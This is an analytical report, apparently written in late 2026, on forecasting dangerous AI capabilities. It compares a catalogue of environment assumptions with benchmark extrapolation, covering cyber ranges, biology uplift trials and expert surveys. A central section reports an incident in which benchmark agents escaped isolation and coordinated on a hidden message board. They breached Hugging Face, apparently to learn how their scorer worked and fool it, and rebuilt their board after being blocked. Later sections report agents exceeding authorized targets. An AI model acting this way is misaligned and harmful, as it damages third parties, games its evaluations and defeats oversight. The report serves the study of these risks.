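AISI nevertheless describes the results as a rapid advance in cyber capability since April. After the Hugging Face incident in July, AI safety experts argued that OpenAI's models had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's own risk framework, according to the newsletter Platformer. Under the part of the definition that Platformer quotes, a model is Critical if, given tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Neither condition explicitly includes people defending the target, so a model could meet the definition and still fail against networks with a security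 team.

Tests by the security company Irregular on real software and hardware suggest that newer models still have limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on easy challenges rose from 14 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent with GPT-6 Astra, and on hard challenges from 17 to 39 percent, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" category. On a separate test of complete attacks, average success rose from 27 to 59 percent.

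With these two models, the success rate on Zero Energy went from 0 to 100 percent. A moderate improvement can produce such a jump because errors compound over the stages of an attack. In a ten-stage attack, raising the success rate at each stage from 60 to 95 percent raises the overall success rate from less than 1 percent to about 60 percent. A catalogue entry based on complete attacks is therefore likely to change with little warning, but scores on the separate stages could show the improvement earlier.

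### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious case was a real attack in July, well before the Zero Energy results. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found one another, got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

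In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days they spent at OpenAI examining the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly took part. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes about 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

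Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the required proof without exploiting anything, but they believed that the scorer would read a record of their actions and reject a proof obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting that proof. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to find a way to fool it.

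OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on agents looking for the solutions to their tasks. The explanation based on the scorer seems better supported, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, but the AI agents they used to analyze them were often unreliable, and a small part of the activity was missing.

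All five assumptions failed at least in part. The agents had to explore systems they couldn't see, without a manual, over several days. They didn't know exactly what counted as success, and they worked among other agents. This fits the catalogue's central idea that real-world harm happens where the assumptions are false. But for two of the assumptions, their failure wasn't a barrier to the agents.

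The agents had a reason to attack because they did not know how the scorer worked. If they had known, they could have submitted their answers and stopped.

The other agents also made the attack easier. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent got into a Hugging Face server by reproducing what another agent had shared, although the same model later failed every run on Zero Energy. With only one column for other agents, the catalogue won't distinguish allies, which make a task easier, from opponents, which make it harder.

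The lack of a guaranteed solution mattered here too. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have not been solved by any model. These tasks make up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work longer. A test in which every task has a solution would probably have given little warning of this behavior.

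The evidence is more mixed on whether agents still need a stationary environment. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI shut down the compromised service where agents had kept an earlier message board and blocked some of the routes they had used. By July 8, agents had created a new board by another route. But these agents were new runs of a model that had picked up similar habits in training, so the new board doesn't show that a single agent adapted to a change. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, and the last meaningful attack on it came that day.

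Speed may have mattered more than the ability to adapt. OpenAI reports that the agents went from a first foothold to administrative access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A network whose administrators change passwords once a month is effectively stationary for an attacker that needs half a day, and also for GPT-6.2 Astra in its 15-hour runs. An agent that needs a stationary environment can still do serious damage if it finishes before anything changes, so the catalogue should compare how fast the environment changes with how fast the agent works. The defenders at Hugging Face took about two days to shut the agents out, and OpenAI didn't find evidence that its agents were responsible until July 20.

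OpenAI had earlier internal warnings. On May 12, 60 days before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a file. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call decided the run could continue. OpenAI now acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Someone with these records could have noted in May that agents no longer stayed within the single-agent setting their designers had intended. A public catalogue couldn't have included this, because OpenAI didn't disclose the incident until July 21.

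OpenAI calls the incident an outlier. In its later experiments, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of at least 100 when they had the harness and instructions its customers use. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. The company has an interest in these conclusions, but they are consistent with Vaid's finding that agents' willingness to cheat varies greatly with the model and setting. These results concern how agents tend to behave and are not evidence that the agents were less capable.

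### Advice on biology

Someone who wants to make a pathogen may need only advice from a model. The person does the laboratory work and notices when something goes wrong, so all five assumptions can hold while the model answers questions, as they do in a written exam.

One such exam, the *Virology Capabilities Test* by Götting and colleagues (2025), covers practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists scored 22 percent on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44 percent. The score indicates how much useful advice a model could give, but not whether a novice could follow it.

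Trials with people have produced different results for planning and laboratory work. In a trial Anthropic reported in May 2025, participants wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent on average, against 25 percent for those with only the internet. Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In July 2025, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biology, also as a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

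In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. Of those who could use language models as well as the internet, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet.

Those percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on completing the whole sequence. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. A pooled estimate put its success on a typical task at 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The trial suggests that a better plan doesn't necessarily help much at the laboratory bench, where manual skill matters and mistakes may not show for days. It is weak evidence about today's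 models, which are much stronger than those of mid-2025.

Whatever the true effect was, a forecaster relying on the catalogue would have had no warning about biology. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted their precautions in 2025. ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can manage without known rules, came out in March 2026, and leading models still scored only 0.26 percent. The companies had acted on results from written tests and from trials in which people received advice. The main remaining barrier may be the person's practical skill, which is not an environment assumption.

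### Which assumptions each danger requires

The cases suggest that different dangers depend on different assumptions failing. The table separates the assumptions that must fail before harm is possible from those whose failure would mainly increase its scale. The entries are inferences, and the first two dangers have the least direct evidence.

| Danger | Agents must first manage without | Managing without these would increase the scale |
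|---|---|---|
| Advice to someone making a pathogen | None of the five | Short horizon and known rules, if agents ran more of the project themselves |
| Finding unknown flaws in widely used software | Known rules, in part | Short horizon |
| Taking over a network that nobody is watching | Observability, short horizon and part of known rules | Stationarity and the single-agent setting |
| Staying inside a network while defenders respond | All five | – |
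| A large group of agents attacking without permission | Observability, known rules in part and the single-agent setting | Short horizon and stationarity |

The second danger, finding flaws in common software, requires relatively little of an agent because anyone can study a copy. The copy stays the same, nobody defends it, and a failed attempt has no consequences. An agent that works only under these conditions could still find a flaw that affects thousands of real networks, and a person or another program might then exploit it there.

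A network intruder has to manage without all five assumptions when a security team is trying to remove it, but an attacker can look for a network without such a team. Active defenders therefore affect how many organizations are exposed more than whether any are exposed. At $168 a run, one attempt on each of 100 networks like Zero Energy would cost about $17,000, so an attacker could afford many failures.

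Nobody knows how many real networks resemble Zero Energy closely enough for this calculation to apply. Zorz notes that most organizations rely on cloud services, which the range didn't include. A real network may also contain old or forgotten systems that make it easier to enter. The Hugging Face incident is stronger evidence that agents can break into a real company, but it involved hundreds of agents instead of one.

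A person can also make up for an agent's weaknesses. If an agent fails when a password changes, a human attacker could notice and give it new instructions. AISI's results don't include this kind of help, and Zorz reports that AISI expects human guidance, a better harness or a larger budget to improve them. The table's entries for network attacks therefore apply to agents working alone. With a skilled person's help, an agent could contribute to an attack even if its part of the work still depended on several more of the assumptions.

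Safeguards may delay harm after a capability appears. For the tests in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary user couldn't expect the same results. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Models that anyone can download are harder to control. In 2025, AISI found that they trailed the leading models in cyber tests by 6 to 10 months, and it has since measured a smaller gap. If a lag of up to 10 months applied to GPT-6 Astra, a downloadable model could match it by about mid-2027. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether downloadable models will make even the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

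## How earlier forecasts turned out

No published forecast of dangerous capability uses a dated list of dropped assumptions, so the catalogue has no track record. The idea is about ten years old, though. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, suggested building the textbook's distinctions between environments, such as full or partial observability, into models of AI progress. He also pointed out that evaluations of this kind described what AI could do at one moment, not how fast it was improving.

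People have extrapolated benchmark scores for years, so forecasts based on them have a longer track record than forecasts based on the catalogue. The catalogue's nearest equivalent is past claims that AI lacked a particular ability and that this lack was a barrier.

### How an index merges benchmarks

A single benchmark is informative for only a short time. At first every model scores near zero, and a year or two later every leading model scores near 100 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks to get a longer record. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

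expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D))).

C is the model's capability (its index value), and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the model should score 50 percent. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The benchmarks ARC-AGI (a set of static puzzles) and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08, respectively. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, but only from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML.

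C, D and α can't be measured directly, so a program looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores together. This allows comparisons between models that have no test in common. If an easy test has scores for an old model and a middling one, and a hard test has scores for the middling one and a new one, the middling model's two scores help show how much harder the second test is. With enough overlaps, all the models fit on one scale. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

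*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presented the original version of the method, fitted to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The resulting index explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks.

The single number hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* warns that a highly specialized model may get a low value even if it is very capable in its own field. The index also reflects the assumptions built into its benchmarks. If the rules stay fixed in nearly all of those benchmarks, a higher value shows little about how well a model handles rule changes.

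### Extrapolating the index

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the leading models' scores on their index and found a rise of 0.55 units a year on its original scale, where GPT-5 scored 2.65. They also fitted a formula that converts the index into a time horizon. Extending their line 15 months from GPT-5's release in August 2025 gives a time horizon of 38 hours in November 2026, with a range of 24 to 66 hours due to uncertainty in the slope. METR's figure that month was about a working week.

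That is an impressive result for a formula from 2025, although luck played some part. The formula overestimates GPT-5's own time horizon by about a third, and METR changed its tasks in the meantime. The index rose faster than the forecast line, which on today's scale reaches 166 to 170 in November 2026, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sets the lower anchor. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which puts progress roughly three to seven months ahead of the forecast.

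Extrapolation does worse when the trend changes. Ho and colleagues checked what a forecaster would have predicted in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They chose that date because it was the hardest case they could find, and the forecast for the following year was slightly too low. Looking back, they dated the change in trend to April 2024, when growth rose from about 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Someone who kept using the old rate for the next two years would have been a full year behind.

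Ho and colleagues also tested whether the index could quickly detect an acceleration in progress. When simulated progress suddenly doubled in speed, their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But in simulations where the speed stayed the same, it falsely reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate.

### Predicting the scores of agents

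Agent benchmarks are closer to the catalogue's subject because agents act over many steps. The main attempt to forecast them builds on 2024 work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto on "observational scaling laws". They compared existing models across many benchmarks and found that one factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in scores. A forecaster could use this factor to predict other results, but for a new model family had to test some of its models first.

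In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the benchmark scores of models that didn't exist yet. Their best methods use a straight line to predict general ability from the release date, then an S-shaped curve to convert ability into a benchmark score. They measured ability either by the common factor or by an Elo rating, which is based on people choosing the better of two models' answers.

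The methods were tested by fitting each to older models and predicting the scores of newer models on six benchmarks of written questions. The table shows the typical error for leading models, in percentage points.

| Starting point | No middle step | Through Elo rating | Through common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute in both two-step methods, probably because it also reflects improvements in training methods. An error of 8 to 10 points is small enough for the forecasts to be useful. However, some test periods lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer forecasts.

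In February 2025, "Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would score 87 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and that agents in a simple harness would score 54 percent. Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the 87 percent forecast was slightly too high. The paper also predicted that the best agents would reach 90 percent on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, around December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from April 2026 to April 2029. For matching experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which reflects real uncertainty but is too wide to plan around.

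### Eighteen months of forecasts

Most published forecasts combine trends with personal judgment. In October, Todd (2026) scored a set of them, including his own from a panel he joined in August 2025, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
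| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

FrontierMath consists of very difficult math problems with known answers. Todd had expected models to reach 97 percent in 2030, and his forecasts were higher than most. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did somewhat better.

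Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend continued. He also misread low scores. Under the index formula, going from 10 to 20 percent takes about four times as much progress as going from 10 to 12, and going from 2 to 4 percent takes almost as much as going from 10 to 20. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2 to 4 percent and expects another two points next time will guess far too low.

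Both mistakes depart from careful extrapolation, so Todd's results count more against cautious judgment than against the use of scores. Bolder judgment instead overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in their own scenario of very rapid progress. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75 percent.

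High scores were also weak predictors of some effects people cared about, such as changes in employment and economic output. Most forecasters expected no large change in either by late 2026, and Todd reports that they were right.

### Milestones in expert surveys

Surveys of AI researchers ask about abilities that AI lacks, so they are closer to the catalogue than benchmark forecasts are. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 about when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, with about 250 researchers answering for each task. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 50 percent chance within 15 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The predicted date is the year in which the average reaches 50 percent.

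| Task | Predicted date | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | September 2026 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems good enough for top journals | 2045 | Hundreds of open problems solved by October 2026 |
| Match a novice at a randomly chosen computer game within ten minutes of play | By 2033 | Partly, in ARC-AGI-3's simple games, in September 2026 |
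| Beat the best StarCraft II players using only video of the screen | By 2033 | Still open, though AlphaStar ranked in the top 0.2 percent in 2019 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 | Still open |

The mathematics forecast was wrong by more than two decades. Experts were still no more optimistic shortly before the event. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 researchers put the same milestone at about 2054. Todd himself later estimated a 7 percent chance of reaching it by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, a gap many people would have called a barrier.

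The two survey tasks about games most resemble environment assumptions. Respondents expected AI to do both within ten years, so they didn't regard unknown rules, hidden information or opponents as distant barriers. The task closest to a dangerous capability was to find and patch a security flaw in a widely used open-source project, which they also expected by 2033. Nothing in the recent evidence quite matches that task. Bogaart and colleagues report that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, but it worked backward from patches that hadn't yet reached users, so somebody had already found the flaws.

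Survey forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents who were asked for the year when the chance would reach 50 percent gave a date 17 years away, while those who were asked for probabilities by fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) adds that the result depends on how analysts fit and combine the answers.

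Even so, the change in the 2023 survey is too large to dismiss. The combined date for this milestone moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers mostly revised their expectations after seeing the progress.

### Long-term decisions and unfamiliar games

Russell made a more direct claim about one of the five assumptions in his 2022 essay, arguing that general-purpose AI needed conceptual breakthroughs in several areas, including decision-making over long timescales, and that these breakthroughs were "inherently unpredictable". He thought it overly optimistic to expect more data and computing power to be enough. He also expected the field to return from systems that learn everything from data to ones built on logic and probability.

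The horizon then grew much more predictably than this suggests. METR's trend line starts in 2019, three years before the essay, and has risen so steadily that a formula from 2025 roughly predicted the figure for late 2026. The expected return to logic and probability hasn't happened among the leading models, which are still large neural networks.

Russell's view can reasonably be defended. Ho and colleagues describe reasoning models as a paradigm shift, and extrapolation in September 2024 missed them, so a breakthrough may well have occurred at a time nobody could have predicted. METR's tasks also last a week at most and have clear goals, unlike running a company for years. But the breakthrough made an existing trend steeper, while Russell's argument suggests that progress would stall without it. His essay's claim that AI lacked a second ability, the cumulative use of knowledge in learning,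 has held up better. In Epoch AI's card-game test, leading models didn't improve over 30 games.

ARC Prize saw unfamiliar games as a sign of what AI still lacked. While building *ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark of such games, it wrote on the project's page that new ideas were needed and that AI was still far from matching people. "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI" (artificial general intelligence), it concluded. The gap looked enormous when the benchmark launched in March 2026, but by September GPT-6 Astra, with general memory features, had closed it on this benchmark.

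ARC Prize's statement set a condition that AI must meet before it counts as general. It gave no date, so it was not a forecast, and nothing in it is false. It would be a mistake to infer from a large gap that closing it would take a long time. The statement also doesn't imply that AI became general once the gap closed.

### Reassurance and alarm

A list of missing abilities can be used to argue that danger is far off because an assumption still holds, or that danger is near because an assumption has just stopped holding. Either argument can fail whether or not the other does, and the two have different track records.

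A forecaster who repeated the reassuring conclusion every year from Deep Blue's victory in 1997 until 2024 would have been right nearly every time. But that record shows little skill, because always predicting "not this year" would have produced the same one. To be useful, the reassurance had to stop before the danger arrived, and in the recent cases it did not. In 2025, companies adopted precautions over biological risks, which a model could raise by giving advice even if agents still needed all five assumptions. In July 2026, when agents broke into Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, had an official ARC-AGI-3 score of 7.8 percent.

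These failures have different causes. In biology, the supposed barrier didn't block the danger. In mathematics and unfamiliar games, the barrier was real, but agents overcame it much sooner than its size suggested. A better catalogue could fix the first problem by listing which assumptions each danger depends on, but fixing the second requires some measure of how fast agents are improving, which scores provide. One reassuring claim, that agents can't yet stay inside a network while a capable security team responds, remains untested. No result so far contradicts it, but the other barriers seemed just as hard to overcome until shortly before agents no longer faced them.

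Every alarm about general danger from game-playing programs was false. There are too few cases among general models to calculate a rate. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 came two months after the attack on Hugging Face and three months before the announcement that the model had taken over AISI's hardened network. The score came too late to warn of the attack, but it looks like a useful warning of the takeover.

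These errors also have different consequences, since a false alarm may lead a company to run unnecessary tests, while false reassurance may lead it to skip necessary ones. Brundage suggested that a plausible order in which tasks become easy to automate could help policymakers even without dates. Using the catalogue to raise an alarm is likewise easiest to defend when it gives no dates and is treated as a reason to run a particular dangerous-capability test now.

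### Hindsight and the choice of examples

The comparison so far favors extrapolation, partly because of how people choose and score the examples. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reaches almost the opposite verdict from Todd's. Only one of the five predictions it had settled by September had come true. The other four all overestimated the pace of progress, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Both verdicts may be right for their own samples, since the site collects the most prominent public predictions, which tend to be bold, while Todd used mainly measurable questions from a panel, over a period that began after progress had sped up.

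Timing creates another bias, because a forecast for 2050 can be shown to be too slow as early as 2026 but can't be shown to be too fast until 2050 has passed. Scoring done today will therefore find more long-range forecasts that were too slow than too fast. In the expert survey, the most striking error is in mathematics, while forecasts for house wiring and other physical tasks can't yet be counted as errors. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers moved their forecasts earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for the other 11.

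Barrier claims are also harder to score than numerical forecasts. Russell quoted and agreed with the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who estimated in 1977 that the necessary breakthroughs would take "five to 500 years". No outcome in 2026 could prove that estimate wrong. Pimpale and colleagues published a number and a month, so anyone can check how far off their forecast was.

The two kinds of forecast predict different things. Predicting next year's benchmark score from this year's is easier than predicting when an ability will become dangerous, and none of the extrapolation studies attempted the latter. To compare the two methods fairly, researchers would have to choose the dangerous events in advance and use both to predict them.

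## Comparing the catalogue with benchmark scores on the same events

Three events in 2026 allow a rough comparison of the catalogue with benchmark scores. In April, a model completed an attack on AISI's simulated company network for the first time. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face. In December, AISI announced that two models had taken over a hardened network, Zero Energy. Anyone writing rules for the catalogue now knows how all three turned out, so the comparison can reveal weaknesses in a signal but can't confirm that it works.

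### What would count as a better forecast

Lead time is the time between a signal and the event that follows it. A miss is an event with no signal before it. A false alarm is a signal that no event follows within a fixed period, such as six months. Without a time limit, nearly any signal would eventually be followed by an event, because AI is improving so fast.

The catalogue's added value matters most to people who already follow a capability index. Anthropic used an index of this kind when it evaluated the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, according to an online guide, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20 percent chance based on the index, then raises it to 40 percent after seeing the catalogue. A common penalty for forecasts is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Raising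 the forecast cuts the penalty from 0.64 to 0.36 if the event happens and increases it from 0.04 to 0.16 if it doesn't. Over many such forecasts, the catalogue lowers the average penalty if more than 30 percent of the events happen.

The result also depends on what counts as an event. In the October 8 edition of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) linked to Epoch AI data showing that cyber incidents had stayed flat since Claude Fable 5's release in June. An alarm raised that June was right if the event is a model taking over a hardened test network within six months, but looks false so far if the event is a general rise in attacks. This comparison counts demonstrated capabilities and the one serious incident as events.

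### The catalogue in December 2026

An assumption counts as dropped here if a general model, in a standard harness, succeeds at least 50 percent of the time on tasks where the assumption is false. A standard harness is the test maker's own, or one that contains no knowledge of the test. A long task is one that takes a person at least eight hours. Results from cyber ranges don't count, because they already record attacks on networks, which the catalogue is meant to predict. The dates are the models' release dates. Test results often come out later, so these dates make the catalogue's signals look slightly earlier than they were.

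| Assumption | Entry | Best evidence under these rules | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | Dropped, August 2025 | GPT-5 completed 85% of customer-service tasks in which the customer held some of the facts | The customers cooperated |
| Short horizon | Dropped, February 2026 (doubtful) | METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours | The figure was about 7 hours on METR's private tasks |
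| Known rules | Dropped, September 2026 (in part) | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 | The games still show when the player has completed a level |
| Stationarity | Not dropped | GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 24.8% of coding tasks after a change | It coped with the mildest kind of change more than half the time |
| Single-agent setting | Doubtful | Claude Opus 5 made money among competing vending-machine agents | The test has no pass mark, and nobody has published a test against a capable security team |

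The horizon entry would be firm by November 2026, when METR's figure reached about a working week. The known-rules entry depends on how much the model reasons before it acts. In the standard harness, ARC Prize measured 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting and 54.8 percent two settings lower, but 38.6 percent at medium, a score that would leave the entry blank. The highest setting is the fairer choice. It also cost less, about $26,000 for the whole test against $48,000 at medium, because the model needed fewer actions.

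An ARC-AGI-3 score penalizes extra actions, so it isn't strictly a success rate either. Claude Opus 5's score of 30.2 percent in July could mean that it completed every level with about 1.8 times as many actions as people took, or that it completed a minority of the levels efficiently. A rule based on completed levels might therefore have given an earlier date.

### Three alarms and three events

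To take over a network that nobody is watching, an agent must be able to work without three of the catalogue's assumptions: observability, a short horizon and, at least in part, known rules. An alarm that required all three entries would have gone off on September 3, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. An alarm that required only the entries for observability and a short horizon would have gone off on February 5, with Claude Opus 4.6.

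A forecaster has to infer a danger level from past results, because the index doesn't define one. In Epoch AI's September 1 edition, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.0 and GPT-5.5 scores 158.7. Opus 4.6 never completed April's range. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Claude Mythos Preview's first result. From about May, a forecaster could therefore have treated a score near 159 as a warning. Mythos Preview has no score in that edition, so the index can't show whether the first success in April was surprising.

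| Event | Strict catalogue alarm (September 3) | Looser catalogue alarm (February 5) | Index alarm (May) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: attack on a weakly defended range | Miss | About 2 months | Miss |
| July: break-in at Hugging Face | Miss | About 5 months | About 2 months |
| December: takeover of a hardened range | 89 days | Already on | Already on |

The looser alarm has the best lead times, but the only reason to leave known rules out of it is that the strict alarm failed. Leading models scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in April, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in July. A forecaster would have been wrong to conclude from these scores that agents still needed known rules, or that attacks on real networks were therefore some way off.

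The strict alarm's 89-day lead over the December announcement also overstates how much warning it gave. GPT-6 Astra got its ARC-AGI-3 score on the day OpenAI released it, and the same model could presumably have taken over the network that day, which would make the lead time over the capability itself zero. The two earlier alarms came too early. Both were already on when GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, and Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, so they gave no indication of when hardened networks would become vulnerable.

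The Hugging Face incident is a poor test of either signal. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model that had neither a public index value nor an ARC-AGI-3 score. The attack also depended on how the agents tended to behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test modeled on the incident that gives a model a difficult or impossible task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Capability rose between the two models while this tendency fell, so neither the catalogue nor the index could forecast a repeat.

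Direct tests of hacking skill gave the earliest warning of the April 2026 event. No model could complete AISI's expert-level cyber tasks before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI had also halved its estimate of the doubling time for the cyber time horizon in February 2026, two months before the event. Forecasters could follow these results instead of inferring hacking skill from performance on unfamiliar video games.

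If any of the events counts as a hit, all three alarms were followed by one within six months. This reflects how often such events happened in 2026 more than how good the alarms were. An alarm raised on January 1, without any data, would have had longer lead times than all three.

### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

The strongest evidence for the catalogue comes from the eight weeks between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The general index rose slightly, but success on unfamiliar games and on the hardened network rose sharply.

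Epoch AI revises its index, so both scores have to come from the same edition. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Sol 162 and Astra 166, a rise of four points. The September 1 edition gives Sol 161, and Bogaart and colleagues give Astra 169 in November. Combining the September 1 score for Sol with either score for Astra would give a rise of five or eight points instead. In the meantime Epoch AI had changed its statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents the change as a way to estimate uncertainty better. It moved recent models' scores by only about one point on average, but scores also shift whenever new test results arrive.

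| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 47 | 53 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Irregular's medium-difficulty challenges | 15% | 30% |

The second row is from Artificial Analysis (2026), which put Astra six points above Sol on its index. OpenAI reports the results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. These benchmarks test whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, whereas Irregular's challenges involve finding unknown flaws in real systems.

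Four points on the index can't be compared directly with 55 percentage points on another scale. According to Epoch AI's guide to the index, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched, so a four-point gain would have lengthened the horizon by about 74 percent. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, gaining four points takes more than three months.

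The index formula gives a fairer comparison. The older ARC-AGI puzzles have a slope of 0.21, and at that slope a model that scored 7.8 percent and then gained four index points should score about 16 percent. Reaching 62.7 percent would require a slope of about 0.75. Either the new games separate models unusually sharply, or Astra improved at learning hidden rules by much more than it improved in general. Either way, the ARC-AGI-3 result contained information that the index value did not.

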